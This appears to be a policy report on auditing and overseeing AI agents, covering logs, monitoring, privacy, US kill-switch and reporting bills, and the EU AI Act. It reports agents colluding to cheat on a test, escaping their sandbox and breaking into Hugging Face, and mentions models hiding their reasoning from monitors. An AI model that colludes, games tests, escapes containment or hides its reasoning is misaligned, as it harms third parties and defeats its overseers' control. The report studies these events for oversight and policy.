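*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft for the IETF, divides an agent's history into four kinds of record: conversations and approvals, actions on outside systems, handovers of authority from one party to another, and changes in what an agent may do. The last kind matters because permissions can change during a task. If Nadia had raised her £900 limit halfway through the booking, an investigator would need to know whether the agent paid before or after the change.

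Each action record in the design includes the time, the agent that acted, the person it acted for, the system it contacted and the operation it requested. It also includes the agent's authority at that moment and when that authority expires. An identifier for the whole task and a reference to the event that led to the action allow the record to be connected to others.

Designers disagree about how much content to store. Under the Singapore guidance, developers should capture inputs, tool calls, results and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a much smaller record, containing the agent, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details sent to the tool. A hash is a short code computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. With such a log, Nadia could prove when the booking agent called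 the payment tool, but she couldn't read which city it had chosen. If the booking company later produced the full message, an auditor could hash it and check whether the result matched the log. The design does not yet record who delegated to whom, which is a serious gap when three companies share a task.

Logs should also record failed actions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders. When the order system limits its requests, the agent gives generic advice instead. Without a record of the refused request, an investigator might conclude that the agent had misunderstood the customer.

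An agent's written reasoning can also help investigators, though they shouldn't assume it is truthful or complete. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. They also cite evidence that penalising such reasoning in training can teach a model to hide what it is doing.

Logging and monitoring agents produces a lot of data. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can build AI agents, unlike human agents, to record their own work in detail, but that these agents operate too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists how to collect and store these records efficiently as an open research problem.

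### Joining the records of several companies

Nadia's wrong ticket involved an American assistant, a booking agent from Singapore and a German payment agent. If each company and the airline had kept good logs, an investigator could have joined them into one account:

| Entry | Time (UTC) | Recorded by | Event | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:00 | Assistant's company | Nadia asks for a refundable return flight to San José, for a coffee growers' meeting, up to £900 | – |
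| 2 | 10:00:04 | Assistant's company | Assistant sends the dates, "San José" and the £900 limit to the booking agent | 1 |
| 3 | 10:00:05 | Booking company | Booking agent receives the request | 2 |
| 4 | 10:00:31 | Booking company | Booking agent picks a non-refundable £840 fare to San Jose, California, and asks for payment | 3 |
| 5 | 10:00:33 | Payment company | Payment agent finds the price under the limit and pays | 4 |
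| 6 | 10:00:35 | Airline | Airline issues the ticket | 5 |

The word "refundable" is lost between entries 1 and 2, inside the assistant's company, and the city is first wrong in entry 4. The table doesn't show who was at fault, but the companies can no longer dispute what their agents sent to one another.

Joining the logs requires a shared task identifier. The assistant creates one when Nadia makes her request and includes it in its message, and every later agent passes it on. Each company can then find its own entries for this task among millions of others. The references in the last column show the order of the entries.

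Signatures show who wrote each entry, so the assistant's company can't forge an entry by the booking company, and the booking company can't easily disown an entry it signed. Each entry can also contain the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on and exposes the change. But a company that holds both the log and the signing key could rewrite the whole chain. Kuehlewind and Birkholz therefore propose that companies submit important records to an independent transparency log, like the one the Agent Name Service uses for registrations. The log issues a receipt, so nobody can later deny that the record existed in that form.

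Clocks also have to agree. If the booking company's clock ran two seconds slow, entry 3 would show 10:00:03, and the agent would seem to have received the request before the assistant sent it. The references would still give the right order within this task, but they wouldn't help an investigator decide whether the agent paid before its authority expired, or compare the timing of this booking with that of an unrelated one.

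The companies also need a common vocabulary. One might store the airport code SJC and another the words "San José", and a program couldn't determine whether the two entries matched. *AI Identity* notes that both sides of a handover must produce consistent records of it, and that no log standard had been broadly adopted by April 2026. This is still broadly true. The September revision of Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) is still a work in progress and expires on 11 March 2027. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* is a request for a session to discuss a charter for a possible working group.

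No log format can force a dishonest company to keep records. If the booking company recorded nothing, the entries on either side would still reveal the gap. If all the companies agreed to lie, the joined record would be false but might still look consistent. Kuehlewind and Birkholz acknowledge both limits.

### Who would hold the joined record

The Singapore guidance makes whoever operates the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping records coherent. This is sensible inside one company, but in Nadia's case the closest to a coordinator is the assistant's company, which dropped the word "refundable" and would have the most to lose from an accurate account.

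Kuehlewind and Birkholz separate three roles, which different organisations can fill. Each participant writes its own records, an auditing service distinct from the agent signs and stores them, and an auditor reads them. No central body has to join the entries in advance, because the shared identifiers let an auditor join them later.

For ordinary commerce, it is probably best to leave the full records with the companies that made them, store hashes of them in an independent log, and combine the records only after a complaint. A court, a regulator or an arbitrator named in the companies' contracts would then hold the combined record until the case ended. This would avoid a permanent store of everybody's bookings, but the investigator would depend on each company to hand over its part, and one of those companies might be abroad.

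### False alarms

Real-time monitoring is difficult because harmful actions are rare, and careful record-keeping can't solve this. As an invented example, suppose agents on a large platform take 10 million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The detector catches 99 of the 100 harmful actions. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the detector is very accurate by most standards. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the platform would need about 105 reviewers working eight hours a day.

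Blocking every flagged action automatically would save reviewers time but interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions to finish a task has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). That may be acceptable when an alarm only makes the user confirm a purchase, but not when it stops a hospital's order for blood.

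Better detectors help, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for half the alarms to be real. A second detector could recheck the first one's alarms, but this helps less if both rely on similar models that make the same mistakes.

The platform could also monitor fewer actions. Suppose large payments make up 100,000 of the daily actions and 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Monitoring only large payments would produce about 79 real alarms and 100 false ones, which a few people could check. The other 20 harmful actions would go unmonitored. This is a good argument for Chan and colleagues' advice to match monitoring to risk, provided that the platform knows which actions are risky.

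In practice, nobody knows the detector's error rates this precisely. AISI revised its monitor for detecting cheating in its tests several times to reduce false alarms, and it still treats the resulting count as a minimum because the monitor may miss cases. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), also from AISI, found in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

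### Patterns spread over many agents

A monitor that checks one agent at a time can also miss harm that no single agent causes. In another invented case, a small bank reviews any transfer above €10,000. After a rumour spreads, the agents of 5,000 customers each withdraw €2,000 within a minute. Each withdrawal is legitimate and too small to trigger a review, but the total loss of €10 million in deposits endangers the bank.

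A group monitor would add up withdrawals across agents and raise an alarm when the total passed a limit. The bank could build one because it processes every withdrawal. The companies that run the agents couldn't, since each would see only its own customers' share. When the activity is spread across many banks or shops, perhaps nobody sees all of it.

Price-fixing is harder to detect. Chan and colleagues suggest using identifiers to track which agents deal with one another, and watching for signs such as prices that move together. But prices at two petrol stations also move together when the cost of oil rises. A competition authority can use such signs to decide where to look, but they aren't evidence of collusion by themselves.

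Group monitoring also needs data from many people who have done nothing suspicious, which makes the objections to monitoring stronger.

### Privacy and trade secrets

If agents do people's shopping, banking and correspondence, a record of what the agents do is close to a record of those people's lives. Deployers are also better placed to watch agents than anyone has been to watch people, because all the activity passes through one company. A government could demand the data, and a deployer could sell it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may also contain personal data and the credentials an agent used, which makes it an attractive target for hackers.

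Logs can also expose company secrets. The log of a negotiating agent might include the highest price its owner would accept. Even a log without any content can be revealing. Kuehlewind and Birkholz point out that the tracking data passed along with a task includes a shared task identifier, which can show outsiders roughly how large the job is, and a list of earlier participants, from which a supplier might learn which other firms its customer deals with.

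One way to protect privacy is to restrict access to logs. Chan and colleagues distinguish how detailed the data is from how much of it a person may see. A researcher might see only statistics, a regulator might see records without names, and an investigator might see one named user's log after showing an independent adjudicator a compelling need. Removing names offers limited protection because attackers can sometimes work out whom the data describes, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). For logs that cross company boundaries, Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list of earlier participants with a code that only the originating company can decipher.

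Deleting logs quickly limits what thieves can steal, but it also removes records that victims may need. If Nadia noticed the wrong city only when she checked in a month later, a log kept for 72 hours would already have been deleted. Slow harms, like the recruiting agent's bias, require records that are kept for years.

Companies can also store summaries or hashes instead of full messages. A summary is enough to count how often agents make payments, but not to find a missing word. A hash keeps the message private, but if the message is only a price, an outsider can hash every amount up to £900 and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to the message before hashing prevents this. A hash can't restore a deleted message, but if Nadia had kept her own copy, the hash could prove that it was genuine.

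The measures proposed in these replies protect privacy mainly by limiting what the logs can prove. A short-lived log that the user can read is probably enough for a restaurant booking. Agents that move large sums or control equipment justify fuller records, longer storage and an outside custodian.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would turn several of these ideas into national standards. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 9 September 2026, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). The bill responds to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. It also responds to the problem that many organisations don't know how many agents are on their networks, because employees and suppliers can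 bring them in without telling the organisation.

NIST would write standards to help organisations:

- keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, in a form that software can read;
- verify who built and operates each agent (its provenance), without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, hidden malicious instructions and actions outside their approved limits;
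- allow, refuse or withdraw an agent's access at any time.

The standards should also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, and companies bidding for new federal contracts would come under pressure to meet them. A supplier that adapted its agents for the government might then sell the same version to everyone else.

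In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), Gottheimer compares the bill to a driving licence for every agent in the country. The comparison overstates what the bill would do, because a driving licence is compulsory. Each organisation would also have its own separate inventory. A hospital could use its inventory to find an agent that a contractor had installed without permission, but the bill's published outline doesn't provide for combining the hospital's logs with a supplier's.

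The bill's supporters include the security firm Palo Alto Networks and two companies that sell domain-name services, GoDaddy and Infoblox. Infoblox praises the bill for promoting agent-discovery methods that build on the domain name system. That may be a good technical choice, but it would also benefit GoDaddy and Infoblox commercially.

The bill had not moved beyond introduction when IANS reported on it on 21 September, and Gottheimer was urging Congress to "get this done". Axios noted that other AI bills had made little progress in this Congress. The bill, like Warner's, will lapse on 3 January 2027 if it has not passed. Even if it became law before then, NIST would have a year to write the standards, so organisations might have to wait until late 2027 for them.

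## Incident reports and powers to stop agents

A log or an alarm is only useful if somebody notices it and can act. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. The victim shut them out, and a week later OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own. American lawmakers now cite the case to argue for duties to report incidents and government powers to stop agents.

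### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of their hacking skills, which each agent was supposed to take alone. Some of them made contact, looked together for ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were in contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

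All the agents in the attack on Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI. This was the simplest of the three settings that Reid and colleagues describe, because one organisation could stop every agent. Yet OpenAI didn't notice the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it on its own, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most of the dates below come from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

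| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | The agents start exchanging messages |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks, and Hugging Face cuts the agents off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | One of OpenAI's internal monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
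| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish separate reports |

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. Mission Local reported that the company had detected irregular activity as early as May. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon after OpenAI did.

### What the outside investigators could examine

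OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study risks from AI, to investigate. Three people spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say when a removal mattered. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

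The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, and why, between 26 June and 13 July. They excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. The report can therefore cover how the agents cooperated, but not whether OpenAI should have caught them sooner.

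The investigators also couldn't run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set, which led them to change the report substantially. The final set of about 1,300 transcripts was too long for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although some of the attacking agents had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it misled them, or that the agents had altered some of the records.

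They also admit worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for its openness, but investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to be gentle. The American agency that investigates plane crashes can start an investigation without the airline's permission and demand records.

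### Would any of the proposed tools have helped?

If the agents had presented an identifier, Hugging Face could have saved time by calling OpenAI during the attack. But an agent that is breaking in has no reason to show who it belongs to. Hugging Face could have refused all traffic without an identifier, but that would also have turned away many ordinary users and programs.

A register would probably have helped less. OpenAI already knew it was running the agents, and the research model behind most of them was not on the market, so a register of commercial agents might not have listed it.

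Shared logs look more promising. When the two companies were in contact on 17 July, Hugging Face had records of what the intruders did, and OpenAI had records of what its agents sent. Comparing times and addresses might have revealed the match that day. But somebody would first have had to suspect a connection, and few companies would give a possible competitor their security logs on a hunch. The logs would also have to be stored where the agents couldn't change them.

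A duty to report would not have sped up OpenAI's announcement. A law allowing 15 days from the discovery on 20 July would have set a deadline of 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's actual disclosure. The duty would matter more for a company that preferred to keep quiet. If it had also covered near misses, a report about the irregular activity in May might have brought outside scrutiny two months before the attack. This is the strongest argument for any of the four tools, although companies can report only the incidents they notice.

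### Reporting duties

California already had a reporting law, SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It covers only some incidents, such as those that injure or kill people, and excludes safety evaluations like those OpenAI was running. An official from the office told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI later asked California to toughen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

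In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California agencies to develop AI safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The state released its next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November, two days after its attorney general sued OpenAI over the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the suit calls the company a public nuisance and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Lawsuits are slow, but this one may reveal facts that the invited investigators had agreed not to look for.

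In the U.S. Senate, Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061) would create a voluntary federal system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers to report confirmed or suspected incidents in confidence to the standards institute NIST. NIST would have a year to set up the system. It would give all reports of the same incident a single identifier, which would be useful for agent networks because the victim and the provider may each see only part of what happened. In July, for example, a shared identifier could have linked a report from Hugging Face to a later one from OpenAI.

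The bill defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. This covers near misses and doesn't exclude tests, so the Hugging Face incident would probably qualify, but nobody would have to report it. The bill's compulsory parts, including a register of publicly available frontier models, concern models about to go on sale. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors and no action since Warner introduced the bill on 21 July.

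The AI Incident Reporting Act, from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI developers to report dangerous activity. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, they would have seven days to do so, and the Commerce Department would pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would decide which models to cover and consult developers on what must be reported. The bill went to a House committee in June, before the attack.

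The Federation of American Scientists notes that there is no universally agreed definition of an AI safety incident, which makes it hard to decide what to report. A high threshold would miss cases like this one, while a low one could leave officials searching for the few that matter among thousands of reports about agents that tried a forbidden command and failed. A reasonable compromise would be to require prompt reports whenever an agent gets into somebody else's systems, even during a test, and periodic summaries of lesser incidents.

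### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on 23 July. The sponsors had a draft ready by 13 July, before either company disclosed the incident. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a company if:

- its AI system took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices;
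- it offers the system to others, for example as an online service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update these definitions every year. Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off its users, and shut the system down completely. They would also have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use. This narrower power is the most useful for agent networks because a provider could stop a group of agents attacking a bank without stopping the hospital's purchasing agent, even if both used the same model.

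Companies would have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) within 15 days of learning of it. The four kinds are interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and loss of control. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied, and DHS would then verify its compliance independently.

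Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. At the $20 million maximum, a company with the minimum $500 million in annual revenue would owe that entire amount after 25 days.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face incident. But the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only technology that a company offers to others. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents left the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However,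 the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied.

The bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-highest post, wants to pass it before this Congress ends in early January, but in September the Senate blocked a similar Republican bill, the AI Emergency Button Act (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The next Congress may take up the idea again, perhaps through the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that includes incident reporting, independent audits and an emergency authority.

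### Objections to a shutdown power

TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, supports a shutdown law in principle but calls detection the "real bottleneck". Marlin adds in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as leaving itself a way back into a network. Bill Gates wants lawmakers to require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism, because people can still switch agents off.

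The July incident supports the point about detection. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time during the attack, but had no reason to until it knew about the attack. Supporters of the bill reply that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut their systems down, and that Congress should settle this before a crisis. A law could require both monitoring and the ability to shut systems down, but the bill requires only the second. It would also give careless companies a small advantage, because the 15 days start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and a company that monitors less will learn of fewer incidents.

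A shutdown order also can't reach criminals who run open-weight or foreign models. Lieu answered in an August interview that closed models from American companies were already breaking into other companies. This is a good reason to start with the American developers, though it leaves agents that use open-weight or foreign models running.

If DHS wrongly shut down a widely used model, every business whose agents relied on it would stop too, which could be expensive. The bill requires DHS to consider graduated responses, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk to critical infrastructure. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and DHS would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last a week before the company got a reply, unless a court intervened sooner.

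Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls. Supporters can take this as evidence that the government already stops models with laws written for other purposes, and that a dedicated procedure with appeals would be an improvement. Identifiers could also help in such cases, because a provider that knows whose agents it serves can stop fewer of them when an order covers only some users.

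Marlin also warns that attackers might try to steal the switch, fake an order or hold the mechanism for ransom. Companies could require several people to authenticate each order, but every extra check would delay a genuine shutdown.

### Automatic brakes in financial markets

Even a fast official takes hours to consult two other agencies, while agents can do serious damage in minutes. Stock markets have faced this problem for longer. On 6 May 2010, a large American investor used a program to sell $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to the report by the two US market regulators, the program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Other programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In what became known as the flash crash, share prices fell by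 a further 5–6% within minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly.

The Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, which probably helped to end the fall in prices. Prices began to recover when trading resumed. The market-wide halt was not triggered because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9% that day.

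Regulators later tightened the market-wide rule. All US stock exchanges now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. If the fall reaches 20%, trading ends for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, the limits on Tuesday would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The pauses give people time to check for errors, find money and decide whether they want to sell.

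The evidence on market-wide halts is mixed. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, but its members were judging their own system, and nobody can know how the market would have behaved without the halts. The halts also didn't prevent losses, as the index closed 12% down on 16 March despite one.

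China had a worse experience. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Trading closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended the rule. It said the rule had done more harm than good, partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, which economists call the magnet effect.

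Agents could produce the same effect. Suppose a rumour prompts 5,000 customers' agents to withdraw €2,000 each from the small bank, which pauses withdrawals once they reach €5 million. The first 2,500 agents would get their customers' money and the rest would have to wait. Once the agents learned of the limit, each would have a reason to withdraw at the first hint of trouble. The bank could reduce this pressure by slowing withdrawals gradually instead of stopping them.

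### No single exchange for agents

A market-wide halt works because a limited number of licensed exchanges follow the same index and must stop together. Agents deal with one another through websites, messages, shared files and payment systems in many countries, and they have no common index whose 7% fall could trigger a halt. Nobody has the authority to stop them all, and a general halt would also stop agents that people need.

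Pausing a trade is also simpler than pausing an agent. A share order can usually wait 15 minutes, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may have cancelled a patient's old appointment without booking the new one. A system for pausing agents would need a safe way to stop each kind of task, such as finishing the current step and then waiting for a person.

Individual businesses can still set up ways to pause or slow the agent activity they control. OpenAI could have set its test to pause automatically if supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than a few messages. A payment firm could pause purchases by agents when their total rose far above normal, and a model provider could slow thousands of instances that suddenly started contacting the same target.

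However, slowing activity in one place can move a problem elsewhere. During the flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares under its own rules while other exchanges carried on, so orders could go to markets with fewer buyers. Regulators responded by introducing pauses in individual shares that applied on every exchange. Payment firms and model providers could also agree on common limits, but an agent paused by one of them could still move to a business outside the agreement.

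## What the EU AI Act requires of agents

A law binds even companies that would decline to join a voluntary agreement on common limits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, is one of the most far-reaching AI laws in the world. It works much like the EU's safety rules for toys and lifts, which require whoever sells a product to make sure it is safe for its intended use. An agent network has no seller and no intended use, so the Act applies to each of its agents separately.

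### How a product law covers agents

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that existing definitions cover them. An agent typically combines a general-purpose AI model with an interface, and the two together form an "AI system", so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The 2026 amendments to the Act mention "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that testing bodies may assess.

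A provider's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, and systems intended for sensitive uses in eight areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education, employment and essential services. The listed uses include scoring a person's creditworthiness but not shopping.

This is awkward for a general-purpose agent, because its users choose the purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not help if the rest of the material suggested that such uses were feasible. A company that turned a general office agent into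 a tool for ranking job applicants would take on the provider's duties.

### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed rules will apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The table follows the amended text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke sets out in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

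| Duty | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration (Articles 49 and 71) | Providers of high-risk systems, and public bodies that deploy them | In force on paper, without practical effect yet |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
| Monitoring during use (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed |
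| Telling people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Providers of high-risk systems | In force on paper, without practical effect yet |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk systems | In force on paper, without practical effect yet |
| Managing the risks of the most capable models (Article 55) | Providers of those models | Applies since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

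Some of the Act's duties are in force only on paper because of how lawmakers drafted the delay. They postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, but the articles on registration, monitoring after sale and incident reports are elsewhere in the Act. Those articles concern high-risk systems, and the article that defines such systems is in a postponed section, so in practice nobody has to register a credit-scoring agent yet. Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

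The exemption in Article 111 could last a long time for agents. If a provider lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. An agent launched in November 2027 could therefore exempt copies started years later. This gives providers a reason to launch early and avoid major updates. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the text doesn't settle this, so it is again unclear when an altered agent becomes a new one. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

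### The duties for high-risk agents

Before selling a high-risk system on the Annex III list, a provider will generally have to enter it in an EU database. The entry gives the provider's name, the system's purpose and the countries where it is available. The public can read most entries, but not those on policing and migration. One entry covers a product, however many instances are running, and doesn't name the instances' principals. Estonia's planned agent code, by contrast, would link an agent to a person. Public bodies must also register their use of a system, but private deployers generally don't have to.

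The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. The logs must be detailed enough to identify risks and follow how the system works, but the Act does not require a shared task identifier, which an investigator would need to join several companies' logs.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and halt them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for agents. Somebody must specify the triggers for a shutdown in advance, which is difficult when an agent works in new situations.

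They also argue that deployers don't clearly have to carry out the oversight measures that providers design, but the text seems to support the stricter reading that they must. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to describe these measures, and must assign trained people with the authority to intervene. Article 26 also lets deployers decide how to implement the measures, which would make little sense if they could ignore them. However, the stricter reading doesn't make a fast-moving agent any easier to oversee.

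Deployers must monitor the system in line with the instructions. If they have reason to think it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale. Article 72 requires this to include, "where relevant", an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. This is the closest the Act comes to a monitoring duty for agent networks. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could use them to explain what such an analysis should contain.

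Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. They usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for the most widespread incidents. The duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this link can be hard to establish when several companies' systems contributed.

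### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 already matters for ordinary agents because it isn't limited to high-risk uses. If a system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. For most companies, a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

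The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to agents that make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and name the person it is acting for. If the provider can't tell in advance whether the agent will interact with people, it should design the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or relies on another AI system's output.

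The request to name the principal goes beyond the wording of Article 50, which mentions only that a person is dealing with AI. Conventus Law, commenting on the May draft, calls the broader duty to disclose wherever an agent could plausibly encounter a person "a meaningful expansion". The Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, but they will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company that ignored the advice on naming principals might therefore win in court, although it would still have to disclose that its agent was AI.

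The guidelines exclude "backend machine-to-machine calls" between agents if the output is not meant to reach a person. A hotel's booking agent and an airline's agent could exchange thousands of such messages without either having to identify itself. This exclusion makes sense because Article 50 protects people from deception, but it means the Act's most immediate rule for agents does little to help agents recognise one another.

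### Duties on the most capable models

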